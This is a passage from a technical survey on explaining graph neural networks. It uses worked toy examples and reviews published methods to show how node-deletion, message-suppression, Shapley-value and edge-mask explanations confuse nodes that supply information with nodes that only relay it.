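The entry $(\hat A^L)_{tv}$ is the sum of the coefficients of all walks from $v$ to $t$. A ReLU can only leave a walk's derivative unchanged or set it to zero, so it can't push the total of the absolute values above this limit. Topping and colleagues (2021) and Di Giovanni and colleagues (2023) used sensitivity analysis to formalise over-squashing. According to *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025), they concluded that poorly connected nodes have small influence scores.

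The limit depends on how many neighbors B has, as well as on distance. In a two-layer GCN with $w=1$, A's influence on C is at most 1/6. If we attach another 98 nodes to B, the limit falls to 1/202, although A is still two hops from C.

B's role as a relay grows at the same time. With every feature and learned weight equal to 1, B originally supplied 0.34 of C's final state and relayed 0.33. With the extra neighbours, it supplies only 0.04 and relays 0.50, about 0.005 from each of 100 nodes. These include C, whose own feature goes to B and back. A method that ranks individual sources would find almost no influence from any of these nodes, while a method that removes nodes would immediately identify B.

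Adding so many sources together can destroy useful information, depending on what the sources have in common. Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, separate the network's sensitivity to a change shared by all nodes of one class from its sensitivity to noise in single nodes. They calculate the first by multiplying the two derivatives for each pair of same-class nodes and adding up the products, and the second by adding up the squared derivatives.

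Suppose a target receives information from ten sources through one bottleneck, and its derivative with respect to each source is 0.1. If all ten sources belong to the same class, the target's sensitivity to the class signal is 1 and its sensitivity to noise is 0.1. If five belong to one class and five to another, sensitivity to the class signal falls to 0.5, while sensitivity to noise stays at 0.1. A bottleneck between the target and a group of fraudulent accounts can therefore transmit the group's fraud signal quite well, even though no single account has much effect. In that case, it would be more accurate to name the whole group as the source than one of its members.

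Rubin and colleagues also distinguish over-squashing from underreaching, in which the network has too few layers for a signal to arrive. More layers fix underreaching and can reduce over-squashing by adding walks, but every added walk still has to pass through the bottleneck.

### How far influence travels in trained networks

Depth sets the maximum distance from which a target can receive information. To measure the distance it actually uses, Bamberger and colleagues take the average distance to all nodes, weighted by their shares of influence:

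$$\hat\rho_t=\sum_v I_t(v)\,d(t,v).$$

Here $I_t(v)$ is $v$'s share in the influence distribution of $t$, and $d(t,v)$ is the distance between them, most simply the number of hops. For linear maps with one feature per node, they prove that this is the only measure that meets three conditions. The measure must ignore interactions received by nodes other than the target, assign a range of $r$ to a target that depends on one node $r$ hops away, and average separate interactions in proportion to their strength.

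C's range in the A–B–C row is 0.8 hops with two layers and 0.97 with four. The range can grow more in longer graphs, but it can still be far below the number of layers. When Bamberger and colleagues applied a GCN's aggregation rule five times along a row of nodes, the resulting task had a reach of five hops but a range of only 1.33.

Bamberger and colleagues then measured six kinds of trained model on data from the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a collection meant to test distant interactions. When classifying patches of images, message-passing networks had a range of about 2 to 3 hops, while two models that let any two nodes exchange information directly reached about 10. Models with longer ranges also performed better, which suggests that this task needs distant information. On two tasks about peptide molecules, ordinary message-passing networks had a range of about 1 hop, and the models with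 longer ranges did no better. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that these two tasks are probably more local than people had assumed.

For the peptide tasks, the model made one prediction for the whole graph, and that prediction has no position from which to measure distance. Bamberger and colleagues therefore measured the range of the node states just before the readout. The figure of 1 hop describes those states and doesn't cover how the readout combined them.

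Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning*, built a task where the required distance is known. Their City-Networks dataset contains the road networks of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London, with up to 569,000 junctions each. A junction's label depends on the longest road distance to the junctions around it, out to 16 hops. All the models they tested became more accurate on City-Networks as they went from 2 to 16 layers, whereas performance gradually fell on Cora and ogbn-arxiv, two standard datasets.

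They measured the average distance of influence in much the same way. For a GCN it was 4.9 hops in Paris and 6.1 in London, compared with 2.6 on Cora. The GCN therefore drew on more distant nodes when the labels depended on them, but most of its influence still came from well inside the 16-hop radius. The distance also depends on the model. On a version of the image-patch task, GraphGPS averaged 7.1 hops and Exphormer only 1.4, although both are graph transformers, which can pass information between nodes without following every edge in turn.

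These measurements give some indication of how much relaying takes place. If messages move only along edges, information from a node $d$ hops away must pass through at least $d-1$ other nodes, so the message-passing networks with a range of 2 to 3 hops must have used at least one or two intermediaries on average. A transformer with a range of 10 may have used none, so a long range isn't evidence of long chains of relays. The measure also doesn't identify the relaying nodes, because it records only where influence starts, not how it travels.

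### Designs that mix less

Xu and colleagues designed the jumping knowledge network, which lets the final prediction use a node's states from every layer instead of just the last. Information that arrived through few intermediaries is still available after later layers have mixed it with other information. One version sets each number in the final state to its largest value across layers. Under the same ReLU assumption, this version's expected influence is a mixture of random walks of different lengths, and the mixture can differ from node to node.

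Across three random splits of the Cora data, this version was most accurate with six layers, at 89.6%, a modest gain over an ordinary GCN, which was most accurate with two layers, at 88.2%. The design preserves shorter routes, but it doesn't separate the sources combined in any one state. If B has already added A's record to its own, reading B's state from an earlier layer doesn't undo the addition.

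The additive part of Xiao and colleagues' tumour model avoids this mixing because it keeps the senders' contributions separate until one final sum. A cell can therefore influence another a few cells away without its signal passing through the cells between them.

The additive part can't represent relays, in which one cell changes a second and the second changes a third. It can attribute the change in the third cell to the first cell, as a direct effect, or to the second cell, whose measured gene activity already reflects the first cell's influence. Cells outside the 49 nearest can't contribute.

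Xiao and colleagues also had to hide some of the data during training, replacing the gene activity of same-type neighbours with the average for that type. Neighbouring cells of the same type tend to be in similar states because they share similar surroundings, so a model could predict one cell by copying another. Hiding this data makes the remaining contributions more credible as effects of other cell types, but it also hides any real influence that the state of one cell has on another cell of its own type. In the model's second, deeper part, the representations of different senders mix again.

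Cooperative graph neural networks keep several rounds of message passing but let each node choose, in each layer, whether to listen to its neighbours, broadcast to them, do both or do neither. A node can act as a relay only if it listens in one layer and broadcasts in a later one. A node that never listens can still be a source.

The record of these choices rules out some routes that would be open in an ordinary GCN. But the routes no longer depend on the graph alone. Each choice depends on the node's state, so changing any node's features can open or close a route for other nodes' messages. A node that listens and later broadcasts still combines everything it has received into a single state.

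## Removing a node, blanking its features and blocking its messages

A node's state mixes information the node supplied with information it passed on, so researchers change something about the node and rerun the trained network. They can blank its features, delete it or its edges from the graph, or set its messages to zero without changing the graph. A node can look essential under one intervention and irrelevant under another.

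### What each intervention takes away

Blanking B's features keeps all its edges, so information from other nodes still passes through it. The earlier examples showed that blanking measures B's source contribution in a linear network with fixed coefficients. In a network with ReLUs or attention, the measurement also includes any effect B had as a gate.

Structural deletion takes B or its edges out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure. This ends both B's supplying and its relaying, but it can also change the weights on messages that never touched B. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, describe both effects for a GCN without nonlinear functions. Removing an edge blocks the messages that would have crossed it. It also lowers the degree of the nodes at its two ends, which gives the messages on their other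 edges larger coefficients. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of coefficients, $\hat A_{-e}$ is the same matrix recomputed without edge $e$, and $X$ holds the features, then the node states after $k$ layers change by

$$\Delta(-e)=\big(\hat A_{-e}^{\,k}-\hat A^{\,k}\big)X.$$

The blocked messages and the larger coefficients both end up in this one difference, so its size can't show how much each contributed.

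Chen and colleagues use the formula to estimate how the learned weights would have differed if the edge had been missing during training. Explaining why a trained network made a particular prediction instead requires keeping the weights fixed, because a node can shape what the network learns and still have no effect on that prediction.

Message suppression sets chosen messages to zero and leaves the graph and its coefficients unchanged. Suppressing every message B sends to other nodes, in every layer, removes all walks that start at or pass through B and end at another target. In a linear network, this lowers the output by $S(B)+R(B)$. Blanking B's features lowers it by $S(B)$ alone, so subtracting the second drop from the first gives the relay contribution, $R(B)$.

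In a network with gates, it helps to blank B's features first and then suppress its messages. In the earlier ReLU example, the second step lowers the output from 7 to 1. This drop of 6 is B's contribution as a relay, which removing B directly did not show.

Another option is to block the messages B receives and leave the ones it sends. In a two-layer linear network, this removes exactly the information B relays and keeps the information B supplies. With three layers, it also removes any of B's own information that travels to A and back before going on to C.

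### How deletion can hide a relay

Suppose the A–B–C network has two layers, and each node takes the mean of its own state and its neighbours' states. The features are A = 5, B = 0 and C = 1, and the target is C. After one layer, B's state is (5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2 and C's is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the output is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. B's own feature adds nothing to the output because it is 0, but B relays 1 of the 1.25. The other 0.25 comes from C's own feature, which stays at C through both layers.

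Blocking B's messages lowers the output by 1, the amount B relayed. Deleting B lowers it by only 0.25, because C then has no neighbours and averages its state only with itself. The 1 from C's own record passes through both layers at full weight instead of being halved twice, which adds 0.75 to the output and offsets most of the loss.

With smaller values for A's feature, deletion is even more misleading:

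| A's feature | Original output | Output with B deleted | Output with B's messages suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

When A's feature is 3.5, deleting B has no effect, although B relays three quarters of the output. When A's feature is 2, deleting B raises the output, as if B had been lowering it. The GCN coefficients happen to give the same numbers in this row, so the problem isn't limited to mean aggregation. The problem does not arise in the plain-sum network, where the two interventions always agree.

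Deleting B is still a reasonable way to find out what the model would predict if B had never dealt with C. Suppression is better for finding out whether C's score depended on information that came through B.

### Estimating the effect of deleting every node

Deleting nodes one at a time is slow on a large graph. Li and colleagues needed about 41 hours to do it for ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, using a variant of GAT called DrGAT. Their method, NORA, estimates the effect of each deletion using one forward pass and one backward pass in total. This effect is the total change in the predicted class probabilities of all the other nodes, so NORA doesn't explain the prediction for a single target.

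Li and colleagues' estimate for node $v$ combines the three effects of removal described earlier:

$$F(v)\approx\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\hat d_v^{\,L-1-i}\,\frac{d_v}{d_v+\beta}\left\|\Big(f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_v^{(i)}}\Big)\circ h_v^{(i)}\right\|_p+k\,\delta_v .$$

Here $f$ is the sum of all nodes' predictions, $d_v$ is the node's degree, and $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The sum over layers covers the lost state and its knock-on effects. Each term multiplies the node's state in one layer by the gradient of $f$ with respect to that state. At $i=0$ the state is the node's own features, so that term resembles a source score. The later terms use states that already contain other nodes' information, so they mix the node's role as a source with its role in passing messages on.

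Information that stays at a node from one layer to the next would count more than once in this sum. The factor $d_v/(d_v+\beta)$ roughly corrects for this, and $\hat d_v$ makes a similar correction for the knock-on effects. To derive both factors, Li and colleagues assume that all nodes have the same degree, state and gradient, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

The term $\delta_v$ estimates the change in weights from the degrees of nearby nodes, and $k$ sets how much it counts. The estimate uses the rules of GCN and of GraphSAGE, a model that takes a mean over neighbours, so it is less accurate for attention. NORA also adds the sizes of the lost messages and the changed weights, so the two cannot cancel. This makes some sense for class probabilities, because a fall in one class and a rise in another both change the prediction. In the mean network above, however, a loss of 1 and a gain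 of 0.75 would add up to 1.75, when the real change is 0.25.

Li and colleagues compared NORA's estimates with real deletions in four citation networks and two Twitter networks, using six kinds of GNN. They tuned the method on the real effects for 10% of the nodes and tested it on the rest. The correlation between estimated and real effects ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. NORA beat the alternatives in most tests, although a method that learns a mask over nodes did better in three of the four Twitter tests. On ogbn-arxiv, the estimate took less than a minute, but measuring the real effects needed for tuning would still take roughly a tenth of the 41 hours.

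The parts of the formula were also tested separately. For DrGAT's classification of papers in ogbn-arxiv, the structural term alone, which uses no features or gradients, had a correlation of 0.909 with the effect of deletion, the same as the full method. Without that term, the correlation fell to 0.147. On the smaller Twitter network, where the task was to predict users' politics, the structural term alone reached only 0.625, while the rest of the formula reached 0.951 without it.

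The ogbn-arxiv result suggests that the effect of deleting a node can depend mainly on how well connected it is. But well-connected nodes aren't necessarily relays, because they also send their own features to more neighbours. The ten most influential papers in ogbn-arxiv included those that introduced the Adam training algorithm and the ResNet image model. Deleting the Adam paper might change the predictions for other papers because its own features were informative about them or because it linked them to one another, and NORA's score doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

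### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee that deleting edges has the same effect as suppressing their messages. Adding a message of zero must never change the aggregate, and a message's coefficient must not depend on which other edges exist. If both conditions hold in every layer, the surviving messages have the same values and weights under either intervention, so each node ends up in the same state. The prediction is then also the same if the readout uses only the final node states.

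GIN meets both conditions because it sums messages with a coefficient of 1. GCN fails the second condition because its coefficients depend on node degrees, and GATv2 fails it because the attention weights on a node's incoming messages must sum to 1. Mean aggregation fails the first condition because a message of zero still counts in the denominator.

In a network that adds up weighted messages, the difference between the interventions at node $v$ after one layer is

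$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v),$$

where $U$ is the set of removed edges. The whole difference comes from messages on the edges that remain. In the A–B–C row, which also fits this form if the mean is written as a weighted sum, deleting B raises the coefficient on C's message to itself from 1/2 to 1. C's state after one layer is therefore 0.5 higher than under suppression.

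Suppression can change some of the weights from the original run. In Di Mauro and colleagues' formula, a coefficient can depend on the node states as well as the edges. In a GATv2 with several layers, suppressing a message in the first layer changes a node's state, which can then change the attention weights in the second. Preventing this would require storing and reusing the original weights.

On small untrained networks, the largest difference in output between the two interventions was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. To find out whether the difference matters after training, Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which here gives each edge a gate, opens the gates gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up the gradients along the way. They built a structural ranking of the edges by placing the gates before the network computed its degrees or attention weights, and a message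 ranking by placing them on the messages afterwards.

They then tested each ranking under both interventions by removing up to half of the edges in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-ranked, and recording how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell. The area under the curve of these drops, called the deletion area, is large when the top-ranked edges have a large effect.

The experiment used nine datasets, all with one prediction per graph. Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, using ten random seeds at each depth from 2 to 5 layers. They excluded one dataset from the main comparison because its models predicted little better than chance, which left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2. The GIN models served as controls, and their outputs under the two interventions differed by less than 0.00001.

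In 10 of the 11 combinations, the structural ranking compared more favorably with the message ranking under deletion than under suppression. In nine of them, each ranking had a larger deletion area than the other under the intervention used to build it. With a GCN on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, the structural ranking led by 0.89 under deletion, and the message ranking led by 0.22 under suppression. The choice of how to remove edges can therefore change which ranking does better.

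The combination with a positive interaction but no such reversal came from a synthetic task called Synth-Dist. This task is particularly relevant to relays because the network had to judge how far apart two identical groups of nodes were, which required combining information along the path between them. The message ranking had the larger area under both interventions, by 1.24 under suppression and 0.11 under deletion. This fits the idea that blocking messages is a better way to find relays, but it is a single task, and the lead under deletion is small.

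The result also depended on what counted as an edge. The main experiment treated the two directions of an edge separately, so removing one could stop information going from A to B but not from B to A. When Di Mauro and colleagues grouped the two directions, each ranking had the larger area under its own intervention in all 11 combinations. The results of a follow-up with GNNExplainer were less clear. The same learned ranking scored differently under the two interventions in seven of the 11 combinations, but repeated runs often gave different results.

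Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either intervention is correct or that a larger deletion area means a better explanation. Deleting edges can create chemically implausible molecules, and suppressing messages can produce internal states that never occurred in training. All three GATv2 combinations involved molecules, and the 11 combinations aren't a random sample, so the counts don't measure how common the effect is. Di Mauro and colleagues also changed parts of their analysis plan after an earlier run, which they discarded.

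The experiment has no labels for whether each edge carried a node's own information or another node's, so it can't establish which ranking better separates influential nodes from nodes that only pass messages on.

### Relays that can replace each other

Removing one node at a time can miss a relay even when deletion and suppression give the same result. Suppose node A has a feature of 5, every other node has a feature of 0, and both B and D connect A to the target, C. In a two-layer network that takes the maximum over a node and its neighbours, B and D both have a state of 5 after the first layer, and C has 5 after the second. Removing only B or only D leaves C at 5, because the other still passes on A's value. Removing both lowers C to 0.

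Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, found similar redundancy in ordinary neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They measured how much information about the digit passed through each of 20 hidden neurons. Many neurons that carried this information were not essential, because others carried it too. Hidden neurons aren't nodes in a graph, but removing either one at a time can miss those whose information is also carried by others.

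Hintze and Adami also describe a case in which two neurons carry the same information as a separate group of three. Removing any one of the five loses no information, so all five look equally unimportant. Testing every subset would reveal the two groups, but the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron. Testing them all took about 24 hours for 20 neurons, while a search that removed neurons one by one took 30 seconds.

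### Averaging over subsets

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with redundancy by measuring a node's effect in the company of every possible subset of the others. If $\nu(S)$ is the output when only the nodes in $S$ are present, and there are $n$ nodes, the Shapley value of $v$ is

$$\phi(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni v}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(S\cup\{v\})-\nu(S)\big].$$

This is the average change when $v$ joins, over all the orders in which the nodes could arrive. In the example with two relays, B makes a difference only when A is present and D is not. That happens in one of the six orders of A, B and D, so B gets 5/6 instead of 0.

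The scores still depend on what it means for a node to be absent. The following values keep the target C in place throughout:

| Relays between A and C | An absent node | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | is deleted | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
| B and D | is deleted | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B only | has a feature of 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| B and D | has a feature of 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When B is the only relay for A's information, deleting either node has the same effect, so the Shapley value must give them equal scores. Its symmetry axiom requires equal scores for players that can swap places without changing any outcome. Averaging over deletions therefore can't distinguish a source from its only relay. Averaging over blanked features can distinguish them, but it gives the relays no credit.

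In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) blank an absent node by replacing its features with the average over the graph and keeping its edges. They chose this partly because GNNs perform poorly on the isolated subgraphs that deletion produces. For GNNs with a linear readout, their method skips subsets whose nodes are too far apart to matter. This reduced the number of model runs for a 30-atom molecule from about a billion to 7,693 while keeping the results exact.

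Their method also scores interactions between nodes. A negative score means that the nodes are redundant, and a positive one means that they contribute more together than separately. In the deletion version of the example, the pairwise score is correctly negative for B and D (−2.5), which can replace each other, and positive for A and B (+2.5), which depend on each other. But the score has no direction, so it doesn't show which node in a pair is the source.

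The Myerson value gives credit for connecting other nodes. According to *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), it is the Shapley value of a game in which players can cooperate only if a path within their group connects them. A disconnected group is worth the sum of its connected parts. Suppose an output is 5 when the features of A and C are both present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley values are 2.5 for A, 2.5 for C and 0 for B. If the nodes are linked in a row, A–B–C, the Myerson value gives each node 1.67, because A and C can't cooperate without B.

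B now receives credit for its position, but that credit comes from the graph, not from what the trained network did. If both B and D connected A to C and the network used only the route through B, B and D would still receive the same score. The Myerson value also requires a new edge to change the scores of the two nodes it joins by the same amount. *GStarX* (2022) cites criticisms of this fairness rule and scores nodes in GNNs with the HN value, a different solution from game theory.

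### Choosing a value for "blank"

As the hub example showed, a node's source contribution depends on the value that stands for "blank". In the two-layer mean network with features 5, 0 and 1, the source contributions for three choices are:

| Blank value | A | B | C | Output with every node blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (the mean) | 0.50 | −0.83 | −0.42 | 2 |

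Each row adds up to the output of 1.25, apart from rounding. B is a pure relay when the blank value is 0, but when the blank value is the mean, B has the largest source contribution in the graph, and it is negative. If the feature is the number of fraud reports, using 0 treats B's clean record as no information, while using the mean treats it as evidence of innocence. Either reading can be sensible, so calling B a "pure relay" means little unless the explanation states the blank value.

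Hintze and Adami describe the same difficulty with neurons. If a neuron always outputs 1, fixing it at 1 changes nothing and makes it look useless, while fixing it at −1 might change the result completely. They chose 0 as the closest match to removing the neuron.

Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, treat the blank value and the choice between blanking and deletion as part of the definition of a Shapley calculation. They approximate the calculation with a simpler model of how the output varies across subsets of nodes. On small molecules from Mutagenicity, the standard deviation of the output across subsets was 0.20 with the mean as the blank value, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones. The atoms' features are categorical, so a vector of ones presumably describes an atom that belongs to every category.

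Heidari and Rabusseau's approximation stayed close to the exact single-node scores under all three blank values, so they call the scores robust to the blank value. But they compared each approximation with exact scores that used the same blank value. The comparison shows that the approximation works with all three values, but it doesn't show whether a node keeps its score when the blank value changes.

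Message suppression involves the same choice, since it replaces a message with zero. In the mean network, replacing B's messages with 1 instead would lower the output from 1.25 to 1, the same result as deleting B, because the average of C's 1 and another 1 is still 1. GraphMask, which scores each edge separately at each layer, learns the replacement message instead of using zero.

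## What node scores, edge masks and connected subgraphs leave mixed

Node scores, edge masks and connected subgraphs have no separate mark for nodes that only pass messages on. Depending on the method, such a node gets either no credit or the same mark as an influential node.

### Scores on the input features

Several of the older methods were first developed for image classifiers. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted a number of them to graphs. Their simplest score takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to a node's features, sets the negative entries to zero and measures the size of what remains:

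$$\left\|\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_n}\right)\right\|.$$

To compare this with other scores, take the two-layer plain-sum network on A–B–C again, with C as the target and features of 5 for A and 1 for C. For three values of B's feature, B's scores are:

| B's feature | Gradient | Gradient times feature | Amount B relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
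| −3 | 2 | −6 | 6 |

Like the influence scores in the discussion of depth, B's gradient doesn't depend on B's own feature. It doesn't measure how much B relays either, because it would still be 2 if A and C both had features of 0, leaving B nothing to relay.

Multiplying the gradient by the feature gives the source contribution, so a pure relay scores zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores in this network. Excitation backpropagation, another method that Pope and colleagues adapted, starts with one unit of credit at the output and passes it backwards, dividing it in proportion to each input's activity and positive weight. With B at 0, A gets 5/7 of the credit and C gets 2/7.

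Class activation mapping (CAM) scores the nodes' final states instead of their input features. It weights each number in a state by how much it counts towards the class. Grad-CAM works similarly on any layer, using gradients averaged over all the nodes as weights. Pope and colleagues explained networks that classify a whole graph from the average of its final node states.

If the A–B–C network worked this way and B's feature was 0, the final states would be 11 for A, 12 for B and 7 for C. CAM would rank B first, although all 12 came from A and C. B's score is an incomplete measure of what it relayed, because it covers only the information that was at B when message passing ended. Another 12 went through B and ended at A or C, which CAM counts toward those nodes' scores.

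### Collecting relevance at each layer

To keep explanations from missing connections, Baldassarre and Azizpour propose collecting relevance after every step of message passing, rather than only at the input. They argue that important connections should show up in the intermediate steps, and illustrate this with a diagram in which the route between two nodes becomes visible even though the edges have no features.

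The remedy works well for a pure relay. With B at 0 and C as the target, the relevance at the input is 5 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. One layer later it is 6 for B and 1 for C, so most of the output came through B even though B supplied none of it.

If B's feature is 2, the scores are less clear. The relevance is 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C at the input, then 8 for B and 3 for C after one layer. B's 8 again mixes its own information with what it relayed. A's 5 must have gone to B, because A has no edge to C, but C's 2 could have gone to B, stayed at C or been split between them. Even if no contribution is negative, the scores are consistent with B relaying anything from 5 to 7, and the true figure is 6. Adding B's scores from the two layers would count some information twice, as adding edge scores across layers did.

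Aggregation by maximum causes a different problem, since only one input determines the result. In the earlier example where B and D both relay A's value, a backward pass that follows a single maximum would assign relevance to only one of them. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest searching for all the inputs that would give a similar prediction if selected as the maximum, and sharing the relevance among them. Both B and D would then appear in the explanation.

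Edge scores can also have the same limits as node scores. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) extends gradient maps and Grad-CAM to edges by adding the scores of the messages that an edge's two end nodes produce. In its example model, a node sends the same message to all its neighbours, so an edge between two important nodes can score highly even if the messages it carried made no difference to the output.

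### What an edge mask keeps

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define the best subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, as the one that shares the most information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network fixes $H(Y)$, so the task is to find a subgraph that leaves the network as certain as possible. There are far too many subgraphs to try, so GNNExplainer learns a mask by gradient descent. To explain why the network predicted class $y$, it minimises

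$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y\mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\;X=X_c\big),$$

where $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the target's neighbourhood, which records the edges, and $X_c$ holds its node features. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns each entry of $M$ into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Extra terms penalise large masks and push the values towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the low values.

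The mask gives each edge a single value that every layer uses, so it can't keep the first-layer message, which carries only B's own record, while dropping the mixed message in the second layer.

Suppose C's feature is 0, A's is 5 and B's is $b$. If $m_{AB}$ and $m_{BC}$ are the mask values of the two edges, and the self-loops have no mask, then C's output is

$$5\,m_{AB}\,m_{BC}+2b\,m_{BC}.$$

When $b=0$, B only relays, and setting either mask value to 0 would remove the whole output. GNNExplainer's objective therefore favors keeping both edges. When $b=2$, B supplies 4 and relays 5, and the best mask again keeps both edges. An investigator who saw only the mask couldn't tell whether B's record had contributed anything.

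Ying and colleagues point out that an explanation must let messages flow to the target node, and that an edge cut off from the target can't affect the prediction. GNNExplainer's explanations of single-node predictions therefore tend to be connected, and they include any nodes needed to relay messages from more distant sources.

GNNExplainer can also learn a feature mask, but all the nodes in the explanation share it. The mask could show that fraud records mattered to the prediction without showing whether the important record belonged to A or to B.

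### Why opposing and irrelevant edges look alike

He and colleagues explain much of GNNExplainer's behaviour by the sign of the edge gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to an edge's mask value. For a one-layer linear network that chooses between two classes, they prove that the best mask keeps exactly the edges whose messages push towards the predicted class. For deeper networks, their result concerns one edge at a time. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if its gradient is positive at every mask value from 0 to 1, and 0 if its gradient is always negative.

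They tested this with an experiment that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer designed in 2021. Each graph had 2,000 nodes: 10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and made no mistakes on the test graph. For a node with more red neighbours, edges to red nodes are evidence for the prediction, edges to blue nodes are evidence against it, and edges to grey nodes are irrelevant.

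GNNExplainer kept the supporting edges and gave values near 0 to both of the other kinds. Its masks were almost identical to those from a rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. The average cosine similarity was 0.9979, where 1 means that the masks are the same up to scale. He et al. had to ignore gradients below 0.001, because the penalty on mask size also removes edges with very small effects.

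In a fraud case, the mask would omit a link to an account that lowered the model's fraud score, along with links that had no effect. It would also omit a relay that carried only opposing evidence. He et al. recovered the opposing edges by running GNNExplainer a second time with the other class as the target. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a result with a similarity of 0.9741 to the raw gradients, which include both positive and negative values.

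This experiment had no relays because the network had one layer. Another task used a four-layer network to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node. There, GNNExplainer's similarity to the positive-gradient rule was lower, at 0.8472. If two masks each kept the same number of edges at full value, a similarity of 0.8472 would mean they shared about 85% of those edges, so GNNExplainer can differ from the simple rule when information travels several steps.

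He and colleagues also checked how often the gradient keeps its sign. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers on eight real datasets, and lowered the edges' mask values from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Few gradients changed sign when the models classified nodes, but almost all did when they classified whole graphs, so the result for deeper networks provides little evidence about graph classification. GNNExplainer can still resemble the rule in graph classification, because its extra terms favour small masks with values near 0 or 1.

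Even in a linear network, relaying can make an edge's gradient depend on the mask values of other edges. In the example above, let $b=-2$. The output is 1 with both edges present, so the best mask keeps both. But the gradient for B–C is $5m_{AB}-4$, which is 1 when $m_{AB}=1$ and −1.5 when $m_{AB}=1/2$. GNNExplainer's mask values start at 1/2 on average, so its first step would tend to lower the value of B–C, even though the best mask keeps that edge. Training might correct this once $m_{AB}$ rises above 0.8. But according to He and colleagues' analysis, the term that pushes mask values towards 0 or 1 speeds up movement in the direction of the first step. They acknowledge that treating edges individually may miss such dependencies.

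The practical consequences seem to vary a lot between tasks. In Kasanishi and colleagues' comparison, GNNExplainer recovered 87% of the relevant edges in a synthetic graph where nodes had no features. When the task was to find benzene rings in real molecules, it recovered 44%, compared with 36% for random scores and 99% for a method based on LIME. The LIME-based method weakens random sets of messages and fits a linear model to the results. In another paper, He and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does worse than plain gradients on some real datasets because it largely ignores how big the gradients are.

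Neither of these tests measured whether a method could tell sources from relays. *Infection*, a benchmark in which the correct explanation is a path from an infected node to the target, comes closer to measuring this. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows example masks for this task that have little visible agreement with the correct path, although the methods scored fairly high on average for matching the expected explanations. A method can therefore score well on average without showing how the infection reached a particular node.

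### Searching for a connected subgraph

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches for a whole subgraph instead of scoring edges first. It starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time, keeping only the largest piece if a removal splits the graph, until the subgraph is small enough. Monte Carlo tree search chooses which nodes to remove by trying many sequences of removals and returning to the promising ones.

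To score a subgraph, they treat it as a single player and estimate its Shapley value against the other nearby nodes. They set an absent node's features to zero but keep its edges, because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. In a linear network with fixed coefficients, a subgraph's score is then exactly the sum of its nodes' source contributions. A pure relay adds nothing to this score, as in the earlier Shapley example with blanked features, but it can still appear in the explanation because the subgraph has to be connected.

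Suppose five nodes form a row, the two end nodes each supply half of the prediction for the whole graph, and the three middle nodes supply nothing. To include both end nodes in a connected subgraph, SubgraphX must include all five nodes. If the limit is four, it must drop an end node, and it fills some of the remaining places with middle nodes. In both cases, the explanation marks every node it includes the same way.

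The search can also lose a source. Removing a relay may split the graph, and the largest piece, which the search keeps, may not contain the most important nodes. Yuan and colleagues found that considering the best-connected nodes for removal first made the search about five times faster than starting with the least connected, but lowered fidelity from 0.66 to 0.61. This may be partly because the best-connected nodes hold different parts of an explanation together, though the researchers did not test that.

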